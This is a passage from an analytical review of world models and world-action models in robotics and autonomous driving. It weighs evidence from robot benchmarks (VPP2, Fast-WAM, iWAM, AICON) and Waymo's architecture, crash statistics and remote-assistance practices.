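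Results on physical robots are scarcer. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Robot Report, describes a trial by the robot maker Noble Machines. After half an hour of examples, its robot picked up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container in 15 out of 15 attempts. It then cleared a messy pile of unfamiliar planks in six out of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 80 per cent on the first task and anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent on the second. The summary gives no baseline, so it is unclear whether predicting video helped.

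### How VPP2 gets from an image to a movement

The Beijing company Robotera has published more detail about its model, VPP2. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Video Prediction Policy 2* that earlier world-action models often fail because they predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings and then carry it out. They say this happens because developers train video generators to produce good-looking video rather than accurate physics, and because adding actions to a video generator can damage what it has already learned.

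Their remedy starts with better descriptions of the training videos. An instruction such as "put the cup away" could describe many different videos, so a network trained on it has to guess. The researchers used an AI model to describe how each task proceeds, which hand and object it involves, and how the camera moves. They also trained on whole events instead of fixed-length clips, so that each description matched its video.

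To test this, the researchers generated videos from 50 pictures of robot scenes with instructions, and an AI judge decided whether each video followed its instruction. The original video generator succeeded 4 per cent of the time, VPP2 90 per cent, and a version trained on clips of fixed length 42 per cent. *Principia* found that AI models are poor judges of physics, but human evaluators also compared the videos in pairs.

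When VPP2 controls a robot, the process has five steps:

1. A separate vision-language model turns the user's request into a detailed instruction for the next sub-task.
2. Software arranges up to three camera views into one picture.
3. The video model turns noise into a compressed prediction of the next eight seconds. An ordinary video generator needs many passes to do this, but the researchers trained VPP2 to do it in one, which takes about 0.12 seconds.
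4. A smaller network reads the video model's internal values and generates two seconds of arm movements in about 0.1 seconds.
5. The robot moves, and the process repeats with new images.

The order of training matters for the argument that perception, the model and the planner have to learn together. Guo and colleagues trained the video model first. When they added the action network, they initially froze the video model's main weights and allowed only small adjustments, to protect its ability to handle new scenes. The parts of this system do have to fit each other, but training everything together from the start might have made the predictions worse.

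VPP2 predicts a video of the robot succeeding, and its action network generates actions to achieve that outcome. It does not compare the consequences of different actions, as a planner would. If the video shows a drawer opening, for example, the robot may pull on the drawer without accounting for the possibility that it is locked. SelfWAM instead makes its predicted future depend on the demonstrated action, but only as a training exercise.

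### Whether imagining the future improves acting

The best experiments on this question keep the network and data the same and change only how video prediction is used. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trained a world-action model to predict video but skipped the prediction when the robot acted. In simulation and on real robots, the model did about as well as versions that predicted future video before every movement. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. The paper suggests that video prediction may be valuable mainly for the representations the model learns from it.

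On this evidence, world-action models would not support the middle claim, which requires the agent to use a predictor when choosing actions. They would resemble MR.Q, which learned to predict during training but never used its predictions to act.

*iWAM* (2026) complicates this. It compared the Fast-WAM design with one that generates a future and infers the actions from it. The two did equally well on familiar tasks, but Fast-WAM fell well behind on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. The video model could still make sensible predictions in those cases, but a policy that received features of only the current image could not make good use of this ability.

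The two findings are compatible, because the policy has already learned what it needs for familiar tasks from demonstrations, while on unfamiliar tasks the generated video gives the action network a picture of where to go that it could not have produced itself. This is some of the best support in this field for the middle claim, since generality requires handling unfamiliar tasks.

But *iWAM* also argues that a robot shouldn't need a full high-resolution video to choose a movement, and proposes a learned shortcut that extracts the useful information in a single pass. If the shortcut keeps the whole advantage, the robot needs the video model's knowledge but doesn't need to explicitly predict what will happen.

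*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) tested how much of this knowledge reaches Fast-WAM's movements. The researchers erased the signals about the future from four layers that the action part reads, and compared the result with erasing random signals of the same size. They concluded that the action part used information about the future only weakly, even though it was present. To remedy this, they added layers that convert the predictions into a form suited to action. Singh found something similar in a much simpler agent, whose latent state contained a dot's position in a form that the planner could not use.

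Comparisons between different families of model are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues tested VPP2 against π0.5 and a 14-billion-parameter version of Fast-WAM. The first row of the table gives results for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, on ten kinds of task that none of the models had been specifically trained for. The other rows come from simulations.

| Test | VPP2 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
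| ALOHA robot, new tasks | 58.5% | 40.0% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | 98.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO, new combinations of objects, layouts and goals | 63.9% | 26.8% | 9.4% |
| RoboDojo, 42 two-armed tasks | 32.3% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

VPP2 came first in every row and won nine of the ten ALOHA categories. But π0.5, which doesn't predict video, beat Fast-WAM in every test except the one with familiar tasks. Before the ALOHA trial, the researchers trained both π0.5 and Fast-WAM on all the ALOHA recordings used for VPP2. Video training isn't enough to make a robot cope with new situations. Two other video-based policies also scored at most 10.5 per cent on the new LIBERO combinations.

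VPP2's lead can't be credited to imagination alone, because it was also trained on far more video of people and robots handling objects, with more detailed descriptions, and the models started from different pretraining. To isolate the effect of imagination, researchers would have to train both kinds of network at the same size, on the same videos, captions and robot recordings, and test them on the same new tasks.

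The LIBERO results also show how misleading a test on familiar tasks can be, since a robot that has memorised where to reach will do well until the objects move. All three models score above 96 per cent on the familiar tasks. When testers moved the objects or changed the task, π0.5 fell to 11.0 per cent and VPP2 to 45.0 per cent.

Others report that world-action models did better on real robots. The OpenWAM paper reports that its model, trained on about 6,400 hours of recordings of people and robots, succeeded twice as often as π0.5 on the physical version of RoboDojo. OpenWAM scored 11.9 per cent on the simulated version, so it may still fail at most physical tasks. Researchers at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning had not agreed either, and one workshop there was called "Do Robots Need World Models?"

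### Programs that general models write

A general AI model can control a robot by writing programs for it, without learning to produce movements. In 2022 Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google showed that a language model could write short robot programs from instructions, an approach they called Code as Policies. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that this approach is attracting wide attention again because models have become much better at writing and correcting software.

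*I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes Graph-as-Policy, a recent system from Ken Goldberg's group in which coding agents build a program out of connected modules. One module finds the object in the camera image, another chooses a grip, and a third plans the arm's path. Conventional control software then moves the arm along that path. The agents test the program in a simulator, find the module that causes a failure, and rewrite only that module. In one benchmark, their program performed almost as well as one that robotics experts had built.

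The group also had a model build the simulator, using a physics engine and a short clip of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge. Agents improved the wiping program in this simulation before it ran on the real robot. In one real trial, the robot knocked the bar over, because a bar's weight can't be reliably judged from video.

Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, ran a larger test. Its agents analysed 500 events from working machines and proposed three improvements in about ten hours. The company tried all three on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. It learned only from these trials that two of the changes made the robots slower. The third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour.

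Lorica concludes that learned world models are not always necessary for limited industrial jobs. The physics engine is a world model in the everyday sense, since it predicts what actions will do, but engineers wrote its rules instead of training a network to learn them. It resembles the chess program that plans with rules supplied by a programmer. The agents consult the engine only before the robot acts. This work counts against the need for a separately trained predictor, but it also shows how useful some kind of predictor can be.

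It's less clear how far the approach extends. Code works well when a task divides into steps that existing tools can perform. A program for folding a shirt is harder to write because the shirt can take countless shapes, and nobody has a good module for each one. General models are nonetheless doing well on robot tests. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of trials on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, more than any specialised robot model except VPP2.

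### AICON and behaviour without looking ahead

Oliver Brock's group in Berlin rejects the idea that a robot should search through imagined futures. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's alternative, AICON, which couples perception and action so tightly that the same piece of knowledge serves both.

The paper on AICON gives the example of a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer. A conventional planner would work out a sequence of steps, such as opening the drawer and then picking up the cube. If someone closes the drawer halfway through, the rest of the plan no longer works and the robot has to plan again. AICON contains estimates of quantities such as the cube's position, and relations between them that people wrote down, instead of a sequence of steps. One relation might be that a cube in the gripper moves with the hand.

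When perceiving, the robot uses the relation between its hand and the cube to update its beliefs. If the hand moves and the cube doesn't, the robot probably isn't holding the cube. When acting, the robot uses the same relation to work out how to move the cube. It calculates how a small movement would affect its goal along each chain of relations, and follows the chain with the largest effect.

The effect depends on how strongly the robot believes that each relation currently holds. Suppose it puts the probability that it is holding the cube at 0.05. Moving the hand 1 cm towards the drawer would then bring the cube an expected 0.05 cm closer, so reaching for the cube is likely to have a larger effect. Once the robot has gripped the cube and the probability rises to 0.95, carrying it becomes the better option. If the cube slips, the probability falls and the robot reaches for it again. Programmers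 did not have to specify the order of the steps or write a routine for dropped cubes.

The group has used AICON on a real robot to open drawers and stack blocks, and in other work to push objects and hand them from one robot to another. AICON's main weakness is that it can't use a relation that nobody has written down. Because it follows whatever helps most at the moment, it may also get stuck when a robot has to move away from its goal before reaching it. Mengers and colleagues acknowledge that searching over a whole course of action can avoid this problem.

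AICON looks like a return to Brooks's robots, and its designers say they are proud of the resemblance. But they also cite Richens and colleagues' theorem with approval, and they describe AICON as relying on a world model that sensing continuously updates. They disagree with LeCun about how to use such a model. The design is consistent with the weak claim and counts against the middle one, because its knowledge of consequences isn't in a separately trained predictor.

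### Too few recordings with actions

Every design that learns movements needs recordings of what a robot did as well as what it saw. Recordings of actions are expensive because someone usually has to steer the robot. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, Cosmos 3, a later version of the company's video model, learned from 348 million videos of real-world motion but only 8 million samples of actions.

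Existing recordings are also hard to combine. Guo and colleagues note that a movement to the left may count as positive x in one dataset and negative y in another. They converted their recordings of two-armed robots to shared coordinates before training, so that similar movements had similar numbers. Even then, a command for a gripper can't control a five-fingered hand. Liang and colleagues propose that the general model output only the intended change, such as "cup on shelf", and leave the motor commands to software for each robot.

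Another approach is to guess the missing actions. *DreamDojo* learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video, which contains no record of commands. It infers a code for the action that seems to connect one moment with the next, and uses these codes in place of recorded actions. *GR00T N1* used a video generator to expand 88 hours of robot recordings to 827 hours.

Ordinary video may be nearly as useful as robot video for the early stages of training. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compared a model pretrained on web video with one pretrained on video of remotely controlled robots. After the same kind of further training, the models put objects down an average of 16.1 and 16.0 cm from the target, respectively. Pretraining on web video would help developers who have little robot data, but an error of 16 cm is too large for tasks such as putting a plate on a shelf.

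These results weaken the strong claim that a general agent must learn its world model through physical action. Robots can evidently learn a lot about motion by watching, and then need relatively little practice to connect it to their own arms. But they have all needed some action data, and V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of it were enough only for simple tasks.

### Commands that arrive too late

A robot acts on an image captured earlier, so the scene may have changed by the time it moves. The table gives the approximate time several systems need to turn an image into a command, and how far an object moving at 10 cm a second would travel in that time.

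| System | Delay | Distance the object moves |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.07 s | 0.7 cm |
| VPP2 | 0.22 s | 2.2 cm |
| Gemini Robotics | 0.25 s | 2.5 cm |
| RT-2, largest version | 0.3–1 s | 3–10 cm |
| V-JEPA 2 | 16 s | 160 cm |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the table is only a rough guide. But it does show why most robot companies don't have their robots search through a world model before every movement. V-JEPA 2 could place a cup on a still table but could not have caught a rolling cup.

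Generating movements in batches hides part of the delay, because the robot can carry out one batch while the network computes the next, but it also makes the robot slower to react. If the robot carried out all two seconds of a VPP2 batch before using a new image, its last command would depend on an image more than two seconds old. World-action models can also reduce the delay by skipping the video. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) adds that a wrong video can lead to a wrong movement, so generating the video may reduce accuracy as well as take time.

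### Touch, memory and mistakes

Cameras don't measure force. A full jug and an empty one look the same until someone lifts them, and a video of a hand tightening a lid barely shows how hard it is gripping. The bar that fell over in Goldberg's experiment is one example of this limit. V-JEPA 2's difficulty with boxes may be another, because the gripper had to open almost fully to fit round the box and the model needed finer control than it had. More video is unlikely to fix this. Touch sensors could measure force, but few large datasets include their readings. The strong claim is most likely to be right about tasks that involve contact.

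Many robot policies also see only the latest images. A robot can't tell from a photograph of a pan whether it has already added the salt. For the RoboDojo tasks, Guo and colleagues gave VPP2 the first image of each attempt and eight more from roughly the previous eight seconds. They then let a vision-language model track progress through the task and choose each sub-task. Across five groups of tasks, with 50 attempts each, average success rose from 27.6 to 57.6 per cent. In tic-tac-toe it rose from 0 to 38 per cent, presumably because a robot that moves its arm well still needs to know where to put the piece.

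That large gain from better organisation fits the hypothesis that coordination is a bottleneck. But the vision-language model also added knowledge that VPP2 lacked, including how to play tic-tac-toe, and the researchers had retrained VPP2 to follow sub-task instructions.

Mistakes matter more as tasks get longer. If a robot completes each step with probability 0.95, it finishes ten steps only 60 per cent of the time. If it detects every failure and can retry the step once, it finishes 98 per cent of the time. A robot trained on smooth demonstrations has rarely encountered a dropped cup, so it may not be able to recover from one. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* therefore puts both vision-language-action and world-action models at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, which means a person must still be available to step in.

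These models take new images between batches of movements, so "open-loop", the survey's term for acting without checking the results, is too strong a description. Even with an image of the cup on the floor, though, a policy may not have been trained to pick it up from there. An older method, DAgger, addresses this by letting the robot make its own mistakes and asking an expert what it should have done.

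Physical Intelligence used a similar idea for π*0.6, which it announced in November 2025. The model learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts, and from people who took over when it went wrong. A second network learned to estimate how close the robot was to finishing, and its estimates showed which movements had helped. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, the robot did more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often. The second network doesn't predict what will happen next, so the robot learned to recover from its mistakes without an explicit world model.

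## What self-driving cars and working robots show

In the robot trials described so far, researchers chose the tasks and usually stopped after a few dozen or a few hundred attempts. A driverless taxi has to see, predict and act for hours at a time and handle whatever it meets on the road.

Alphabet's Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had about 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). According to state data, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

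These cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they need no human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as in a particular area and type of weather. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 5 cars, which could drive under all conditions, do not yet exist.

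### How a driverless car joins the parts

The traditional design for a self-driving car has three modules. The perception module turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. The prediction module estimates several possible paths for each moving object and the probability of each path. The planner then chooses a path for the car. Engineers define the data that passes between the modules, so if the car brakes for a plastic bag, they can check whether the perception module classified the bag as a rock.

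The planner can't use anything the list leaves out. A camera image shows the difference between someone waiting for a bus and someone about to step into the road while looking at a phone, but the list records both as a stationary box on the kerb.

Running prediction before planning causes another problem, because a passive forecast leaves out the effect of the car's own actions. Suppose a car has to join a slow queue of traffic. In 100 recorded encounters, the joining car edged forward 20 times, and the driver behind made room in 16 of them. It waited the other 80 times, and the driver made room in 8. A module that predicts before the car has a plan will forecast a 24 per cent chance that the driver makes room, so the planner may wait indefinitely. Edging forward would raise the chance to 80 per cent, assuming the joining cars in the recordings didn't just pick the friendlier drivers.

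The alternative is a single network trained end to end. Waymo's research model EMMA, which Vanhoucke describes in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, takes in images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs points for the car to drive through. It has no hand-designed list that could leave out the pedestrian's phone. But without that list, engineers lose a natural place to inspect or overrule the system. If the car swerves, they can't easily tell whether it misread an object or misjudged what the object would do.

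The system in Waymo's cars is a compromise. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar signals over time. It outputs recognisable objects and also embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, according to Waymo's text reposted in *AI driver learns in simulated environments*. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show that the decoder also outputs the car's driving actions. Gravell's *Waymo AI* adds that the car runs small models trained to copy larger ones, and that a separate safety check, presumably not learned, examines what they propose.

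Waymo uses the fast network because a car at 40 miles an hour travels 18 metres every second, so it can't wait for a large model to reason. Otherwise, Waymo's design is more like its rivals' than its reputation suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* compares the vision-language part with how Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their own systems.

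Waymo's car therefore predicts the future while it drives. But one decoder produces both the predictions and the actions, and the slides don't show whether the car compares possible actions by their predicted results. The design fits the weak claim but is poor evidence for the middle one, which requires a separately trained predictor.

### The crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas.

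| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

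About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, its advantage over human drivers on injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

Serious crashes are rare, so the 95 per cent figure is based on only about three of them. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true average for that distance is nearly nine, that would still be about 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report, so the total could rise.

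Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the best independent check in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study. They read the written account of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After they removed duplicates, crashes during manual driving and incidents such as running over small debris, 736 crashes from all companies remained, and only 22 per cent of these were serious enough for a police call. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of that severity in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

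The advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area. Waymo's San Francisco cars may have driven in busier districts than those drivers did, which would make the 35 per cent an underestimate.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of this study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. They also often drive without passengers, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Hubbard puts the share of miles without a passenger at nearly half in the latest California data. But this can't explain the whole gap in injuries, because Waymo also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

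The types of crash hint at what the cars do well. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent rarer than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48 per cent rarer. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than people did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but a car can do much less to prevent those crashes.

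Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS notes, only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Tesla has run driverless taxis in Austin since June 2025. It relies mainly on cameras and on improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls that route a "false summit". Comparable crash rates for the two companies would help to settle the argument.

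### How much people help

Waymo's driverless cars can request help from remote human agents, who answer questions and can suggest a path round an obstacle but do not steer. Waymo (2026) reports in *Advice, not control* that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to reach an agent in the United States and 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad, and a reply takes a few seconds, so agents can't prevent an imminent collision.

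Seventy agents working round the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. That is too little for a person to watch each car, but enough for frequent help. If each request took 30 seconds, agents who were always busy could answer one for about every three miles driven.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often people help their cars. In a letter the office published (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Waymo says that requests for help per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. Tesla says in its letter that its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

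Both companies say the car can handle the driving itself, and Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The Sokoban player that misread a box's position failed in a similar way.

### World models that stay out of the car

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). The company trained Genie further so that it generates lidar signals as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout, the behaviour of other drivers and the car's own actions in the simulation. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

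Waymo describes this model as the component that generates simulated environments, so despite its name, it has a different job from the World Decoder. Waymo uses it to prepare the driving system for events that the fleet has rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a car uses it while driving.

Engineers can also replay a real encounter in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first. The recording doesn't show how the other driver would have reacted, so the model has to simulate it. If the simulated drivers yield too readily, a dangerous manoeuvre will look safe. The announcement includes many realistic examples but no measurements of how well simulated outcomes match real ones.

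The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses its world model, X-World, in much the same way. According to the 科技日报 article quoted earlier, XPeng uses it during development for tests in which the simulated surroundings respond to the car, for reinforcement learning, and for producing examples of rare situations.

These models are used like Dreamer's predictor, which is used to train a policy and is not needed afterward. Two companies evidently think a learned simulator is worth building, but neither has published a comparison of cars developed with and without one.

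### Robots with jobs

There is much less data on general-purpose robots. One of the fuller accounts comes from Figure, whose humanoid robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina. In November 2025 Figure reported that the robot had worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The company aimed to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly, which would still allow about 900 misplaced parts. The same month, Agility Robotics reported that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers in a warehouse in Georgia.

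These are real jobs, but each consists of a few movements at a fixed station, with objects that the robot has handled thousands of times. The figures also come from the robots' makers, who have an interest in what they count. A total of parts moved leaves out how often someone had to restart the robot or pick up what it dropped. The Ambi Robotics trial described earlier was more informative because the company also reported what went wrong.

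Homes are harder for robots. When 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Such a robot may be useful, but chores it completes with an employee's guidance are not evidence that it can do them by itself.

Newer systems have little track record yet. The 科技日报 article says Motubrain, a world-action model from Zhu Jun's company Shengshu, has completed technical validation in industrial robot work, but it gives no operating hours or failure rates. Waymo's claims are easier to check because the company publishes its mileage and American law requires reports of its crashes, while robot makers face no equivalent requirement.

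### Which part made the difference

Waymo's record is strong evidence that engineers can combine perception, prediction and action reliably enough to outperform people at a difficult task. But the task is bounded, because the passenger sets the goal, the company chooses the streets, and a car that can't determine what to do can usually stop. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for.

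The record can't show how much of the advantage comes from prediction. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, a separate safety check and people they can ask for help, and they operate in places the company has prepared for. Some of the advantage has little to do with intelligence. The cars don't drink, get sleepy or look at a phone, and Waymo says they keep strictly to posted speed limits. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

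Comparing companies wouldn't separate these causes either. If Tesla's taxis crashed more often than Waymo's, the reason could be the lack of lidar, the training data, the choice of streets or the design of the network. To isolate the effect of prediction, a company would have to weaken only that part of the system and test the original and weakened versions in the same encounters, which it could do safely only in simulation.

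### The teenager who learns to drive

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while machines need far more data. He attributes the difference to the teenager's world model. A teenager who already knows that cars can't stop instantly doesn't have to drive off a cliff to learn that it's dangerous.

This argument is about how quickly a driver learns, not how well a machine can eventually drive, so Waymo's success doesn't refute it. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its first public driverless service in 2020. Its 271 million miles don't measure how much driving it needed to learn, because most of them were paid work by cars that could already drive.

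The 20 hours of lessons are misleading too, because a 16-year-old has already been awake for about 90,000 hours and has spent much of that time watching things move and moving among them, often as a passenger in a car. The lessons only have to connect that knowledge to a steering wheel and pedals. LeCun makes the same point. But some robots with no separate predictor also learn mostly from video and then need only a little practice, so quick learning is evidence of prior knowledge but doesn't show what form that knowledge takes.

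The teenager also reaches a much lower standard. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. Twenty hours of practice at 25 miles an hour cover 500 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles, so even a learner with ten times that rate would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious crash during those lessons. Passing a driving test therefore shows that someone can handle ordinary traffic, but almost nothing about how they handle the rare events that determine a safety record.

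A teenager who has just learned to drive can still handle a wider range of places than Waymo's cars. The teenager can take a borrowed car to a town they have never seen, without a company preparing the streets or a human agent on call to answer questions. Waymo's cars are safer than the average adult driver on the roads they serve, but they can't yet drive in a new town without that support.
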